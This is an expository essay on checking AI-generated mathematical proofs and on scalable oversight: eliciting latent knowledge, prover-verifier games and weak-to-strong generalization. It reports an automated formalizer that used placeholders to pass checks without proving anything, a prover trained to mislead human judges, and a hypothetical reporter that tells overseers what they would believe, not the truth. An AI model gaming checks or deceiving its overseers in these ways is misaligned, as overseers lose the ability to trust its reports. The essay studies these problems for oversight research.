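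Hidden assumptions are another risk. *Automation Without Understanding* (Park, 2026) describes two attempts to formalize an AI system's disproof of a conjecture by Paul Erdős about points at equal distances. One automated system filled gaps in Lean's library with placeholders that passed its checks but proved nothing. Another team completed the formalization, but only by adding two deep results to the theorem as unproved assumptions. The checks on the Riemann proof included a list of everything the proof assumes, which contains only Lean's three standard axioms.

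### Learning from the Riemann proof

Certifying the announced proof of the Riemann hypothesis took a day, but understanding it will take much longer. *The architecture of the announced proof of the Riemann hypothesis* (2026), a volunteer-made map of the argument, divides it into one hard estimate and two easier steps. The hypothesis is that all the interesting zeros of a certain function lie on one line. The estimate puts an upper limit on certain weighted sums over prime numbers, throughout arbitrarily late ranges. A zero to the right of the line would push these sums above the limit somewhere, so no such zero exists, and a symmetry then rules out zeros to the left.

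The estimate is the hard part. *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis* (Rubinstein, 2026) is a 265-page guide written with the help of three AI systems. It reduces the main inequality to 13 hypotheses stated in classical language but does not fully prove any of them. Readers can see how the parts of the argument fit together but still have to rely on Lean for the most difficult parts.

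On 25 November, five days after the release, Luke Sernau and colleagues at Anthropic posted a proof of the same theorems that was more than 99.5% shorter, at about 76,000 lines. It was again written with Claude, and Rubinstein reports that six kernels accepted it. The group shortened the proof by rewriting it. Volunteers had already found that deleting unused code would save at most about 8%, according to Jay (2026), in *刚刚，黎曼猜想证明代码暴砍了99.5%！只剩7.6万行*. They also found that the final argument took up only 6.6% of the original and that the rest built the tools for it. Sernau's group also released a second edition of about 300,000 lines, with extensive notes for human readers.

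The shorter version makes reading the proof conceivable. Someone who spent a minute on each line, eight hours a day and 250 days a year, would need about 142 years for the original and less than eight months for the short version, though the short version's lines are probably harder to read. Jay estimates that the short version corresponds to fewer than 1,300 pages of ordinary mathematics, but this assumes that the original would fill 250,000 pages. Alpöge has since called the 250,000 figure a joke, and Landymore puts the real one at 60,000. With Landymore's figure, the same calculation gives only about 310 pages, which seems too few because Rubinstein's guide is already 265 pages long and leaves out most of the hard part.

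The original length was therefore a poor measure of how hard the proof is to understand. The same is true of Anthropic's formal proof of Fermat's Last Theorem, which has 13 million lines. As Xena's *FLT* (2026) explains, it follows an exposition from 1995, and number theorists have understood that argument for decades. The ratio of a formal proof's length to that of its human version, called the *de Bruijn factor* (Computational Complexity, 2026), can be very large.

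A machine can shorten a proof without anyone following it, so a short proof does not show that people have understood it. Better evidence of understanding would be mathematicians using the proof's method to solve a different problem, or predicting which changes to the argument would make it fail.

### Two proofs that experts followed

In November 2026 an AI system run by the startup Physical Superintelligence proved the Aaronson–Ambainis conjecture. Roughly, the theorem means that quantum computers cannot answer yes-or-no questions about typical random inputs by reading exponentially less data than classical computers. This proof also has a Lean certificate, but in this case human experts soon went through the argument and understood it, as Scott Aaronson, who co-posed the conjecture, reported in *Aaronson-Ambainis Conjecture proved!* (2026).

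For the new theorem about compressing samples, Cai and colleagues instead asked a group of AI agents running on Gemini 4 Carbon to settle the conjecture. They didn't suggest an approach, but they specified three levels of success, from a full solution to any bound better than exponential. The agents worked on their own and cost about $344. They first found a bound of about d¹⁶, then improved it to d⁶, d³, d² log³ d and finally d² log² d. For a class with a VC dimension of 1,000, the first bound is about 10⁴⁸ examples and the last is about 10⁸, leaving out constants and some logarithms.

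These improvements made the theorem stronger but didn't make it easier to understand. The researchers then simplified the proof themselves and worked out how its parts relate to earlier ideas, including a voting method from election theory. They mention no formal certificate and take responsibility for the proof's correctness, so readers rely on the proof being short enough for experts to check.

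They clearly learned more than that the theorem is true. For example, they worked out by hand what the method does with only two concepts. They also found the main obstacle to a better bound, which is that nearly all the examples the scheme keeps serve only to determine which concepts may vote.

Experts may have found this proof easier because, like the grandmasters who studied AlphaZero's ideas, they already knew its parts. The Riemann proof combines many areas of number theory, and few people know all of them. Alpöge had not mastered much of the surrounding mathematics when he released the proof.

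### Training models to be easier to check

AI systems make most of their arguments in ordinary language, which a proof assistant's kernel cannot check. In *Prover-Verifier Games Improve Legibility of LLM Outputs* (2024), Kirchner, Chen and colleagues trained a language model to solve grade-school arithmetic word problems with solutions that a weaker model could check. The weaker model learned to tell correct solutions from incorrect ones. The researchers sometimes rewarded the stronger model for correct solutions that convinced the weaker model and sometimes for incorrect solutions that did, so that the weaker model learned to resist misleading arguments.

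People with little time also became better at judging the helpful solutions, although only a model had checked solutions during training. But when the researchers trained the stronger model only to get the right answer, people made nearly twice as many mistakes in judging its solutions as they had before. Training for easily checked solutions, however, raised the model's accuracy only about half as much as training for correctness alone. The experiment also produced a model that was good at misleading people, who became worse at judging the deliberately incorrect solutions as training went on.

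These models are now old, but later ones had the same problem. Jose (2025), in *Reasoning Models Sometimes Output Illegible Chains of Thought*, studied 14 reasoning models and found that most wrote partly unreadable reasoning followed by a perfectly readable answer. When the models had to continue from only the readable parts of their reasoning, their accuracy fell by 53%.

*Mitigating Legibility Tax with Decoupled Prover-Verifier Games* (2026) proposes having one model find the solution and another learn to translate it into a form that is easy to check. Sernau's group did something similar when it rewrote the existing Riemann proof. A translation of ordinary text may be convincing without reflecting how the first model reached its answer. This matters a great deal if people want to know why a system recommends something, but it doesn't matter for a mathematical theorem, since any valid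 proof will do.

### Whether a checked result is enough

Terence Tao and 24 other Fields Medalists argue in *A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics* (2026) that solving famous problems is only a proxy for the real goal of mathematics, which is understanding. They accept that AI can solve major problems, but think treating these problems as a benchmark harms the field. The Clay Mathematics Institute's *Millennium Prize Problems Update* (2026) takes a similar position on the million-dollar prize for the Riemann hypothesis. The institute's principles require both a correct proof and the broad acceptance that comes from understanding it.

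Park argues that understanding has practical value because, unlike a proof, which is a product, it is a capacity that people can use on other problems. When an AI system disproved Erdős's conjecture in May 2026, nine mathematicians checked the argument and published a version in ordinary mathematical language the same day. They could do this only because they had spent years learning the necessary mathematics. If fewer people have that training, it will be harder to notice when a system has proved the wrong statement.

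Others care more about whether results are reliable. Hales (2026), in *What mathematicians should know about the Lean Theorem Prover*, values mathematics chiefly for the dependable support it gives to science and civilization. A checked theorem can provide that support even if nobody understands its proof. For instance, in 1976 Gary Miller devised a method for recognizing primes whose guarantee depended on the generalized Riemann hypothesis. Now that the hypothesis is a theorem, about 106,000 quick checks are enough to prove that a 100-digit number is prime. A programmer can rely on this without knowing anything about the hypothesis's proof.

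Formal checking can also help people who do want to understand a proof. In *Lean for the working mathematician* (2026), Taylor uses it to improve his own research. Leonardo de Moura, who created Lean, points out in the Simons Foundation's *From Trust to Verification* (2026) that formal checking lets mathematicians work with people they have never met. How much it helps depends partly on how the code is written. In *How to Formalize All of Mathematics* (2026), Avigad, Buzzard and colleagues are generally optimistic about AI but warn that a rushed attempt to formalize everything would probably do lasting damage.

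The two views conflict less than they seem to because they concern different uses. A certificate is enough for someone who needs to know only that a theorem is true, but someone who wants to extend the proof or learn what the system knows needs to be taught.

### Plans and judgments of value

Most of the advice people might want from an advanced system has no formal counterpart. Suppose it recommends a sea wall for a town. An engineer can check the calculation that a wall of a given height would hold back a given surge. But no proof can establish how often such surges will occur, because any estimate depends on whether a climate model matches the real climate. Park points out that a valid proof can still rest on false premises or answer a badly specified question. He suggests that systems should state the claims a decision depends on in a form that machines can check, which would at least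 make the remaining assumptions easier to see.

People can check a forecast against what happens later, although a surge expected once in 200 years may come too late for the check to help. It is harder to check whether the town should sacrifice a wetland to protect 50 homes, because no later event will show which answer was right. Debate is one of the few methods that might apply, since the judge only has to make small judgments. But its theorems assume that these judgments are accurate and that a known procedure combines them into the right answer. If people's preferences depend on how the question is phrased, a debater can win by choosing the phrasing, and neither theorem's guarantee covers that case.

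## Supervising a stronger learner with a weaker one

Checking settles one claim at a time, but people also want to train advanced systems to answer well in general. To do that, they have to label examples that the system may understand better than they do. The learner is now the stronger party, because it can represent more concepts or already knows more than its supervisor.

In *Eliciting latent knowledge*, Christiano, Cotra and Xu (2021) imagine an AI system that guards a diamond in a vault. The system considers many plans for operating the locks and other defences, and predicts what a camera will show after each one. Some plans are so complicated that people cannot tell whether the diamond is safe or only looks safe.

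Suppose a person has to label ten plans by whether the diamond is still there at the end (1 for yes, 0 for no). The person understands plans 1 to 6, but the other four are too complicated to follow. The camera still shows a diamond after each of those four.

| | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 | 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The person's label | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | – | – | – | – |
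| The diamond is there | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| A person would believe it is there | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

The six labels fit both concepts equally well. Whichever one the person meant to teach, the learner receives the same labels and so ends up with the same rule L. On plans 8 and 10, where the concepts differ, L can match only one of them. In general, for any two concepts c₁ and c₂ that agree on every case the supervisor can label,

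errors of L if c₁ is the target + errors of L if c₂ is the target ≥ number of cases on which c₁ and c₂ differ.

Here the sum is at least 2, so L makes at least one mistake under one of the two targets. This holds for any learner, so it doesn't help to use a larger model, add more computation, or label the same six plans a thousand times.

The supervisor's labels can still be enough if the learner's class is small. Of all 1,024 concepts on ten plans, 16 fit the six labels. But if a plan's value is always a weighted sum of known features, as in the driving test for robots, ratings of a few plans can determine the weights, and therefore the values of plans that nobody understands. However, if a feature is 0 in every plan the supervisor understands, its weight remains unknown. *Modeling Human Beliefs about AI Behavior for Scalable Oversight* (2025) states more generally that the ambiguity disappears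 if the cases people understand are varied enough in their features.

### Two reporters

To predict what the camera will show, the vault's system must in some sense know whether a robber has tampered with the camera. *Latent knowledge* is knowledge that a model uses but doesn't reveal in its ordinary output. Christiano and colleagues consider adding a *reporter*, a part that reads the system's internal computations and answers questions such as "Is the diamond still there?" People would train the reporter on cases they understand.

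They describe two reporters that this training could produce. The *direct translator* finds out what the system takes to be true and puts it into human terms. The *human simulator* works out what a person would conclude from the video and the plan. In the table, the direct translator follows the second row and the human simulator the third. The two reporters give identical answers on the training cases, so training does not favour the honest one. If the person mislabels even one of the six plans, the human simulator fits the labels better, because it predicts the mistake.

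One remedy is to let a person operate the vault, try to fool other people, and then label the plans truthfully. This adds cases that an ordinary observer would get wrong. But a reporter can still match these labels by simulating a more careful observer who considers every trick a person could think of. Such a reporter fails only on plans that no person could understand, which are the plans where people most need its help.

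*The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (2026) formalizes the problem using a system that answers questions about the weather. The developers see measurements but not the sunshine, so their feedback cannot depend directly on whether the sun is shining. A solution would be a training method that makes the system honestly report its beliefs about the sunshine.

### An order the supervisor did not choose

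By this limit, the labels alone cannot determine the right concept. The learner still picks a concept, and its own preferences may lead it to the right one. This is preference-based teaching, except that the teacher did not choose the order of preference. The learner's architecture, earlier training and training algorithm determine that order, which nobody has written down.

Supervision then succeeds if, for every concept the learner prefers to the target, the supervisor can label some case where it and the target differ. A learner that prefers the direct translator to the human simulator can learn the truth from the six labels, and perhaps from fewer. If it prefers the human simulator, no labels on those six plans will change its answer.

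A supervisor might try to change the order by adding a penalty to the training objective. Christiano and colleagues examined several penalties and found a possible counterexample to each. The table shows three of these penalties and a proposal from the Alignment Research Center's *ELK prize results*.

| What the training penalizes | Why this might favour the honest reporter | How it could fail |
|---|---|---|
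| Complexity | The human simulator needs a whole model of a person, while the honest reporter only translates | If the system's model of the world is very large, translating it may take more than simulating a person |
| Computing time | The honest reporter can reuse conclusions the system has already reached | The training cases may be easy enough to work out from scratch |
| Using results that the system computes late | The system works out the theft before it works out the final picture | If the robber rigs the camera first, the system knows what people will believe before it knows whether there is a theft |
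| Answers that vary too little | Honest answers depend on hidden facts | The human simulator can use the system's internal state as a source of random numbers and vary its guesses |

These counterexamples show that the penalties can fail, but not that they usually do. Christiano and colleagues were looking for methods that work in the worst case, so they rejected a method as soon as they could describe one plausible situation in which it would fail. Experiments are needed to find out how real models order their concepts.

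### Small models supervising GPT-4

The best-known experiments are in *Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (Burns, Izmailov and colleagues, 2024), which used small language models as stand-ins for people and larger ones as stand-ins for superhuman systems. The models belonged to the GPT-4 family, and training the largest took about ten million times as much computation as training the smallest.

For each task, they trained a small model on correct labels, which made it the supervisor. The supervisor then labelled new examples, mistakes included, and a large model trained on those labels. They also trained a copy of the large model on correct labels, to see how well it could do. The *performance gap recovered* (PGR) is

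PGR = (student's score − supervisor's score) / (score with correct labels − supervisor's score).

If the supervisor scores 60%, its student 75% and the copy trained on correct labels 90%, the PGR is 15/30, or 50%. A student that only matches its supervisor has a PGR of 0%. A student with a PGR of 100% scores as well as the copy trained on correct labels, though it can still make mistakes.

| Task | PGR with ordinary training | What helped |
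|---|---|---|
| 22 sets of yes-or-no language questions | Over 20%, and often over 50% for the largest students | Rewarding the student for confidence in its own answers |
| Chess puzzles | Near 0 with the smallest supervisors, over 40% for some pairs close in size | Passing the labels through models of intermediate size |
| Predicting which ChatGPT answers people prefer | About 10%, and rarely over 20% | First training the student on similar conversations without ratings |

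The confidence reward had the largest effect. With the smallest supervisor and the largest student, it raised the median PGR on the language questions from about 25% to nearly 80%. OpenAI's own summary, *Weak-to-strong generalization* (2023), places the resulting model between GPT-3 and GPT-3.5, although its supervisor was at the level of GPT-2.

Results were worst for *reward models*, the task closest to real supervision. These models predict people's preferences, and developers use the predictions to train assistants. Burns and colleagues concluded that ordinary training on human feedback may work poorly for superhuman models. On chess puzzles, larger students also recovered less of the performance gap from the same supervisor, which is discouraging if the gap between people and AI systems keeps growing.

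OpenAI describes the aim as eliciting what the strong model already knows, not teaching it something new, and one measurement supports this. Burns and colleagues used correct labels to train a linear classifier to read the answers from a model's internal values. The classifier was right 72% of the time on the original model and 78% after the model had trained on weak labels, so the flawed labels had made the right concept easier to find inside the model. Training the entire model on correct labels gave 82%.

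The students may have had an unfair advantage, because their earlier training probably included text about similar questions. A superhuman system might know things nobody has written down, and these could be harder to elicit. To test this, Burns and colleagues had AlexNet, an image classifier from 2012, supervise a network that had learned from images without labels. The PGR was still about 40% to 60%.

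### Gain and disagreement

A student can do better than its supervisor only by disagreeing with it somewhere. Charikar, Pabbaraju and Shiragur (2024), in *Quantifying the Gain in Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, proved that under certain conditions the disagreement measures the gain. For predictions of numbers, with error as the average squared difference,

student's error ≤ supervisor's error − disagreement between them.

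Suppose two equally common cases both have the true value 2. The student's features don't distinguish them, so the student gives both the same value, whichever is closest to the supervisor's labels.

| Supervisor's labels | Supervisor's error | Student's values | Disagreement | Student's error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 and 1 | 1 | 2 and 2 | 1 | 0 |
| 3 and 2 | 0.5 | 2.5 and 2.5 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| 2.5 and 2.5 | 0.25 | 2.5 and 2.5 | 0 | 0.25 |

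The student does not learn the part of the supervisor's error that it cannot represent, but it copies the rest. The student is "stronger" here because its features suit the target, although it can represent fewer functions than the supervisor. Charikar and colleagues likewise found that when data are scarce, a less expressive model can have the better representation and should count as the strong one.

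The proof uses the geometry of projections. Let w be the supervisor's predictions, f the truth and s the student's choice, which is the closest point to w in the student's class. Then

‖w − f‖² = ‖w − s‖² + ‖s − f‖² + 2(w − s)·(s − f).

If the last term were negative, moving s a little towards f would bring it closer to w. The new point would also be in the class, as long as the class contains f and every average of two of its members. But s is already the closest point in the class to w, so the last term cannot be negative, and leaving it out gives the theorem.

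Both conditions on the class matter. If the true values are 3 and 1, the student cannot represent the truth. A student trained by a perfect supervisor then has an error of 1, and their disagreement, also 1, measures a loss instead of a gain. Charikar and colleagues also proved a version in which the student can only get close to the truth and sees a limited number of labels, but it adds error terms that shrink slowly. The condition about averages, called convexity, holds when developers train only the last, linear layer of a network, but generally fails when they train the whole network.

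Yes-or-no concepts also lack this property, since the average of a yes and a no is neither. *Relating Misfit to Gain in Weak-to-Strong Generalization Beyond the Squared Loss* (Mulgund and Pabbaraju, 2025) therefore lets the student output probabilities and combine several final layers. This adds an error term that shrinks to zero as the number of these layers grows, and about 100 were enough in the paper's experiments. The theorem also requires training that measures the difference between student and supervisor in the reverse of the usual direction. If the student must assign two cases the same probability and the supervisor assigns them 90% and 50%, the usual training leads to 70% and the reversed kind to 75%.

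*Weak-to-Strong Generalization via Bregman Bias-Variance Decomposition* gives a sufficient condition for weak-to-strong generalization that requires neither convexity nor a student that can represent the truth. The condition is that the student comes close to the "posterior mean teacher", which is roughly an average over the teachers that could have trained the student. Averaging removes errors specific to one teacher but not errors that all the teachers share.

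The table of supervisors also shows that the most accurate supervisor is not always the best choice. The supervisor with labels 2.5 and 2.5 has the smallest error, but the one with labels 3 and 1 produces the better student. *Accuracy Is Not Value* (2026) argues that supervisors should be judged by the error their students inherit, and that nobody can generally infer this error from how often student and supervisor agree. If the true values were 5 and 5, the labels 3 and 1 would produce the same student and the same disagreement, but the student's error would be 9.

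*Representations Shape Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2025) compares the features of the two models to analyse which errors a student inherits. This depends on the overlap between what the supervisor's features miss and what the student's can express. *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (2025) argues that a student that scores 60% can reach 75% by learning from a supervisor that scores 70% because the two models have different knowledge. Its experiments cover 12 pairs of models and 15 language tasks, and *Accuracy Is Not Value* cites them as evidence that such differences matter beyond the supervisor's accuracy.

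### Neighbours with the right label

*Theoretical Analysis of Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (Lang, Sontag and Vijayaraghavan, 2024) explains how a student can outperform its supervisor by looking at how cases relate to one another. In its example, the supervisor is a crude rule for labeling film reviews. A review is positive if it uses "incredible" more often than "horrible", negative if it does the reverse, and otherwise gets no label. The rule would call "an incredible waste of time" positive. A student that only counts words can reproduce the rule exactly and learn nothing more. But a student that gives paraphrases the same label cannot copy this mistake without also mislabeling paraphrases such as "a horrible waste of time".

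Suppose the rule mislabels 100 of 1,000 reviews, and the student is right on 95% of the other 900. Lang and colleagues assume *expansion*, which here means that whenever the student is right on a share u of the correctly labelled reviews, at least a share c·u of the mislabelled ones have a paraphrase among the reviews in that share. With c = 0.8 and u = 0.95, that is 76 of the 100 mislabelled reviews. If the student always treats paraphrases alike, it gets those 76 right too. It then makes 45 mistakes on the correctly labelled reviews and at most 24 on the mislabelled ones, for a total of at most 69, compared with the supervisor's 100.

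They tested this on real reviews with a simple classifier that used a pretrained model's features.

| | Negative reviews | Positive reviews |
|---|---|---|
| Estimated c | 0.85 | 0.50 |
| Rule's errors, where it gives a label | 11% | 33% |
| Student's errors on the same reviews | 4% | 35% |
| Student's errors where the rule gives no label | 16% | 29% |

The student's figures are the worst of five runs. The student corrected its supervisor's errors on negative reviews, where expansion was strong, but not on positive ones. It also did much better than guessing on reviews without labels, because they resembled labelled ones. The estimates of c are only rough evidence that the assumption holds, because they come from a heuristic search. Finding the true worst case would take too long.

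Expansion is plausible for reviews, but it can fail in the vault example. If every theft that people cannot detect looks like a safe diamond on camera, the videos most similar to the thefts are labelled "yes". A student that treats similar videos alike will then label the thefts "yes" as well. The theorem helps only if the student groups cases by what happened rather than by how they look to a person.

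### How much a student can gain

Medvedev, Lyu and colleagues (2025), in *Weak-to-Strong Generalization Even in Random Feature Networks, Provably*, found that a student can outperform its supervisor even when it is a much simpler model than GPT-4. Both of their networks have a fixed random first layer and a trained second layer, but the student is wider. The student's second layer starts at zero, and the student trains on the supervisor's predictions by gradient descent. Training stops early, before the student has learned most of the supervisor's mistakes.

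They also proved a limit. Let L be the supervisor's error as a share of the target's average square, so that always predicting 0 gives an error of 1. If the supervisor is as good as its own features allow, then

student's error ≥ ¾L².

A supervisor with an error of 10% therefore cannot have a student with an error below 0.75%, however wide the student is.

A geometric argument gives this bound. Gradient descent moves each component of the student's function from zero towards the supervisor's value and never past it. The student's function therefore stays inside the ball whose diameter runs from the zero function to the supervisor's function. The squared distance from the target to that ball is

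¼(√(1 + 3L) − √(1 − L))²,

which is never less than ¾L². Passing the labels through intermediate students with the same features doesn't help, because a fraction of a fraction of the supervisor's value is still a fraction of it.

The student trained by the supervisor that answered 3 and 1 had no error. The limit doesn't apply here because the supervisor was less accurate than its features allowed. Scaling its answers down to 2.4 and 0.8 would have reduced its error from 1 to 0.8. The limit also assumes that the student starts from zero. A student whose earlier training has already brought it close to the target can do better, so the theorem doesn't directly restrict pretrained language models.

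In *Quadratic Weak-to-Strong Generalization in Random Feature Networks via Random Matrix Theory*, Oliveira and Paquette (2026) show that students can come within a constant factor of L² for certain simple targets if training stops at the right time. Their formulas rely on an approximation that they have not proved for these networks, although simulations match it closely. A student that keeps training indefinitely ends up reproducing the supervisor. If a target mixes simple and complicated parts, each part may need a different stopping time, which can make the improvement smaller.

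Limiting the number of labels can also filter out the supervisor's mistakes, without stopping training early. *An Active-Bottleneck Mechanism for Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (Zeinalpour and Najafi, 2026) analyzes a linear model in which student and supervisor can represent the same functions and both train to the end. The student outperforms the supervisor only if the number of labels lies in a certain range, because it learns too little from fewer labels and also learns the supervisor's errors from more. *From Linear to Nonlinear* (Oh et al., 2025) reports a similar pattern during the training of a nonlinear network with plenty of data. The student first corrected the labels, but further training could then make it worse.

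In practice, the supervisor would need correct labels to know when to stop training. On their language tasks, Burns and colleagues gained about 15 percentage points of PGR by stopping at the best point according to correct labels, but only about 5 by stopping according to the weak labels.

In *On the Mechanisms of Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, Moniri and Hassani (2025) use a simple nonlinear model to analyse what may be the mechanism most relevant to advanced systems. The student learns the easy features of a task from its supervisor and already has the hard ones from earlier training, so the labels only need to indicate which task the supervisor means.

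### Errors that a student learns to copy

Suppose a supervisor mislabels 30% of cases. If the errors are random, the true concept fits about 70% of the labels, and a concept that differs from it on a share p of cases fits about 70 − 40p per cent. With enough labels, the true concept will fit best. But suppose the errors arise because the supervisor approves every flattering answer, and 30% of answers are flattering and wrong. The true concept still fits 70% of the labels, while "what the supervisor would approve" fits all of them, so adding labels strengthens the evidence for the wrong concept.

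Burns and colleagues found some copying of this kind. Their students agreed with the supervisor more often than the supervisor was right, which is possible only if they repeated some of its errors. The problem could be worse with human supervisors, because language models learn from vast amounts of human writing and may easily predict what a person would say, including the mistakes. The large models in the experiment, by contrast, had not previously been trained to imitate small ones.

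Experiments partly answer the concern that a stronger student will copy its supervisor's errors. Larger students repeated fewer of these errors than smaller ones, although they had more capacity to fit them. The confidence reward reduced copying further, mainly where the supervisor was wrong. However, it relies on the student's own ranking of answers, and it helped little or even did harm on tasks where larger models do worse even with correct labels.

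Another reply is to use several supervisors. If three supervisors are each wrong 30% of the time, independently, a majority vote is wrong only 21.6% of the time. If they all make the same mistakes, the vote is still wrong 30% of the time. *Accuracy Is Not Value* cites evidence that language models on a panel make correlated errors, so the panel provides far fewer independent votes than it has members. People who share a bias would have the same problem.

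Supervisors could also discard any label they are unsure of. This removes some false labels, but the student's preferences then decide the unlabeled cases. It also keeps any false labels that the supervisor is confident in. Methods such as debate are meant to provide better labels, which would help more directly.

*Evaluation-Conditioned Training* (2026) tries to use the difference between good and bad supervision. During training, developers tell the model how reliable the evaluation of each example is, over a range of qualities. After training, they ask it to answer as if for an ideal evaluator. The model might correctly extend the trend in how judgments change as evaluators learn more. It might instead learn only what a somewhat better-informed person would say, like the reporter that simulates a more careful observer. The training examples are consistent with both outcomes, since none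 of the evaluations comes from an ideal evaluator.

It is hard to determine by experiment which of these a student has learned. Computing the PGR requires correct labels, which nobody has for questions beyond human ability. Researchers can withhold the answers to questions they can check and test whether the student gets them right. But a student that recognizes which questions people can check could pass by answering only those truthfully.
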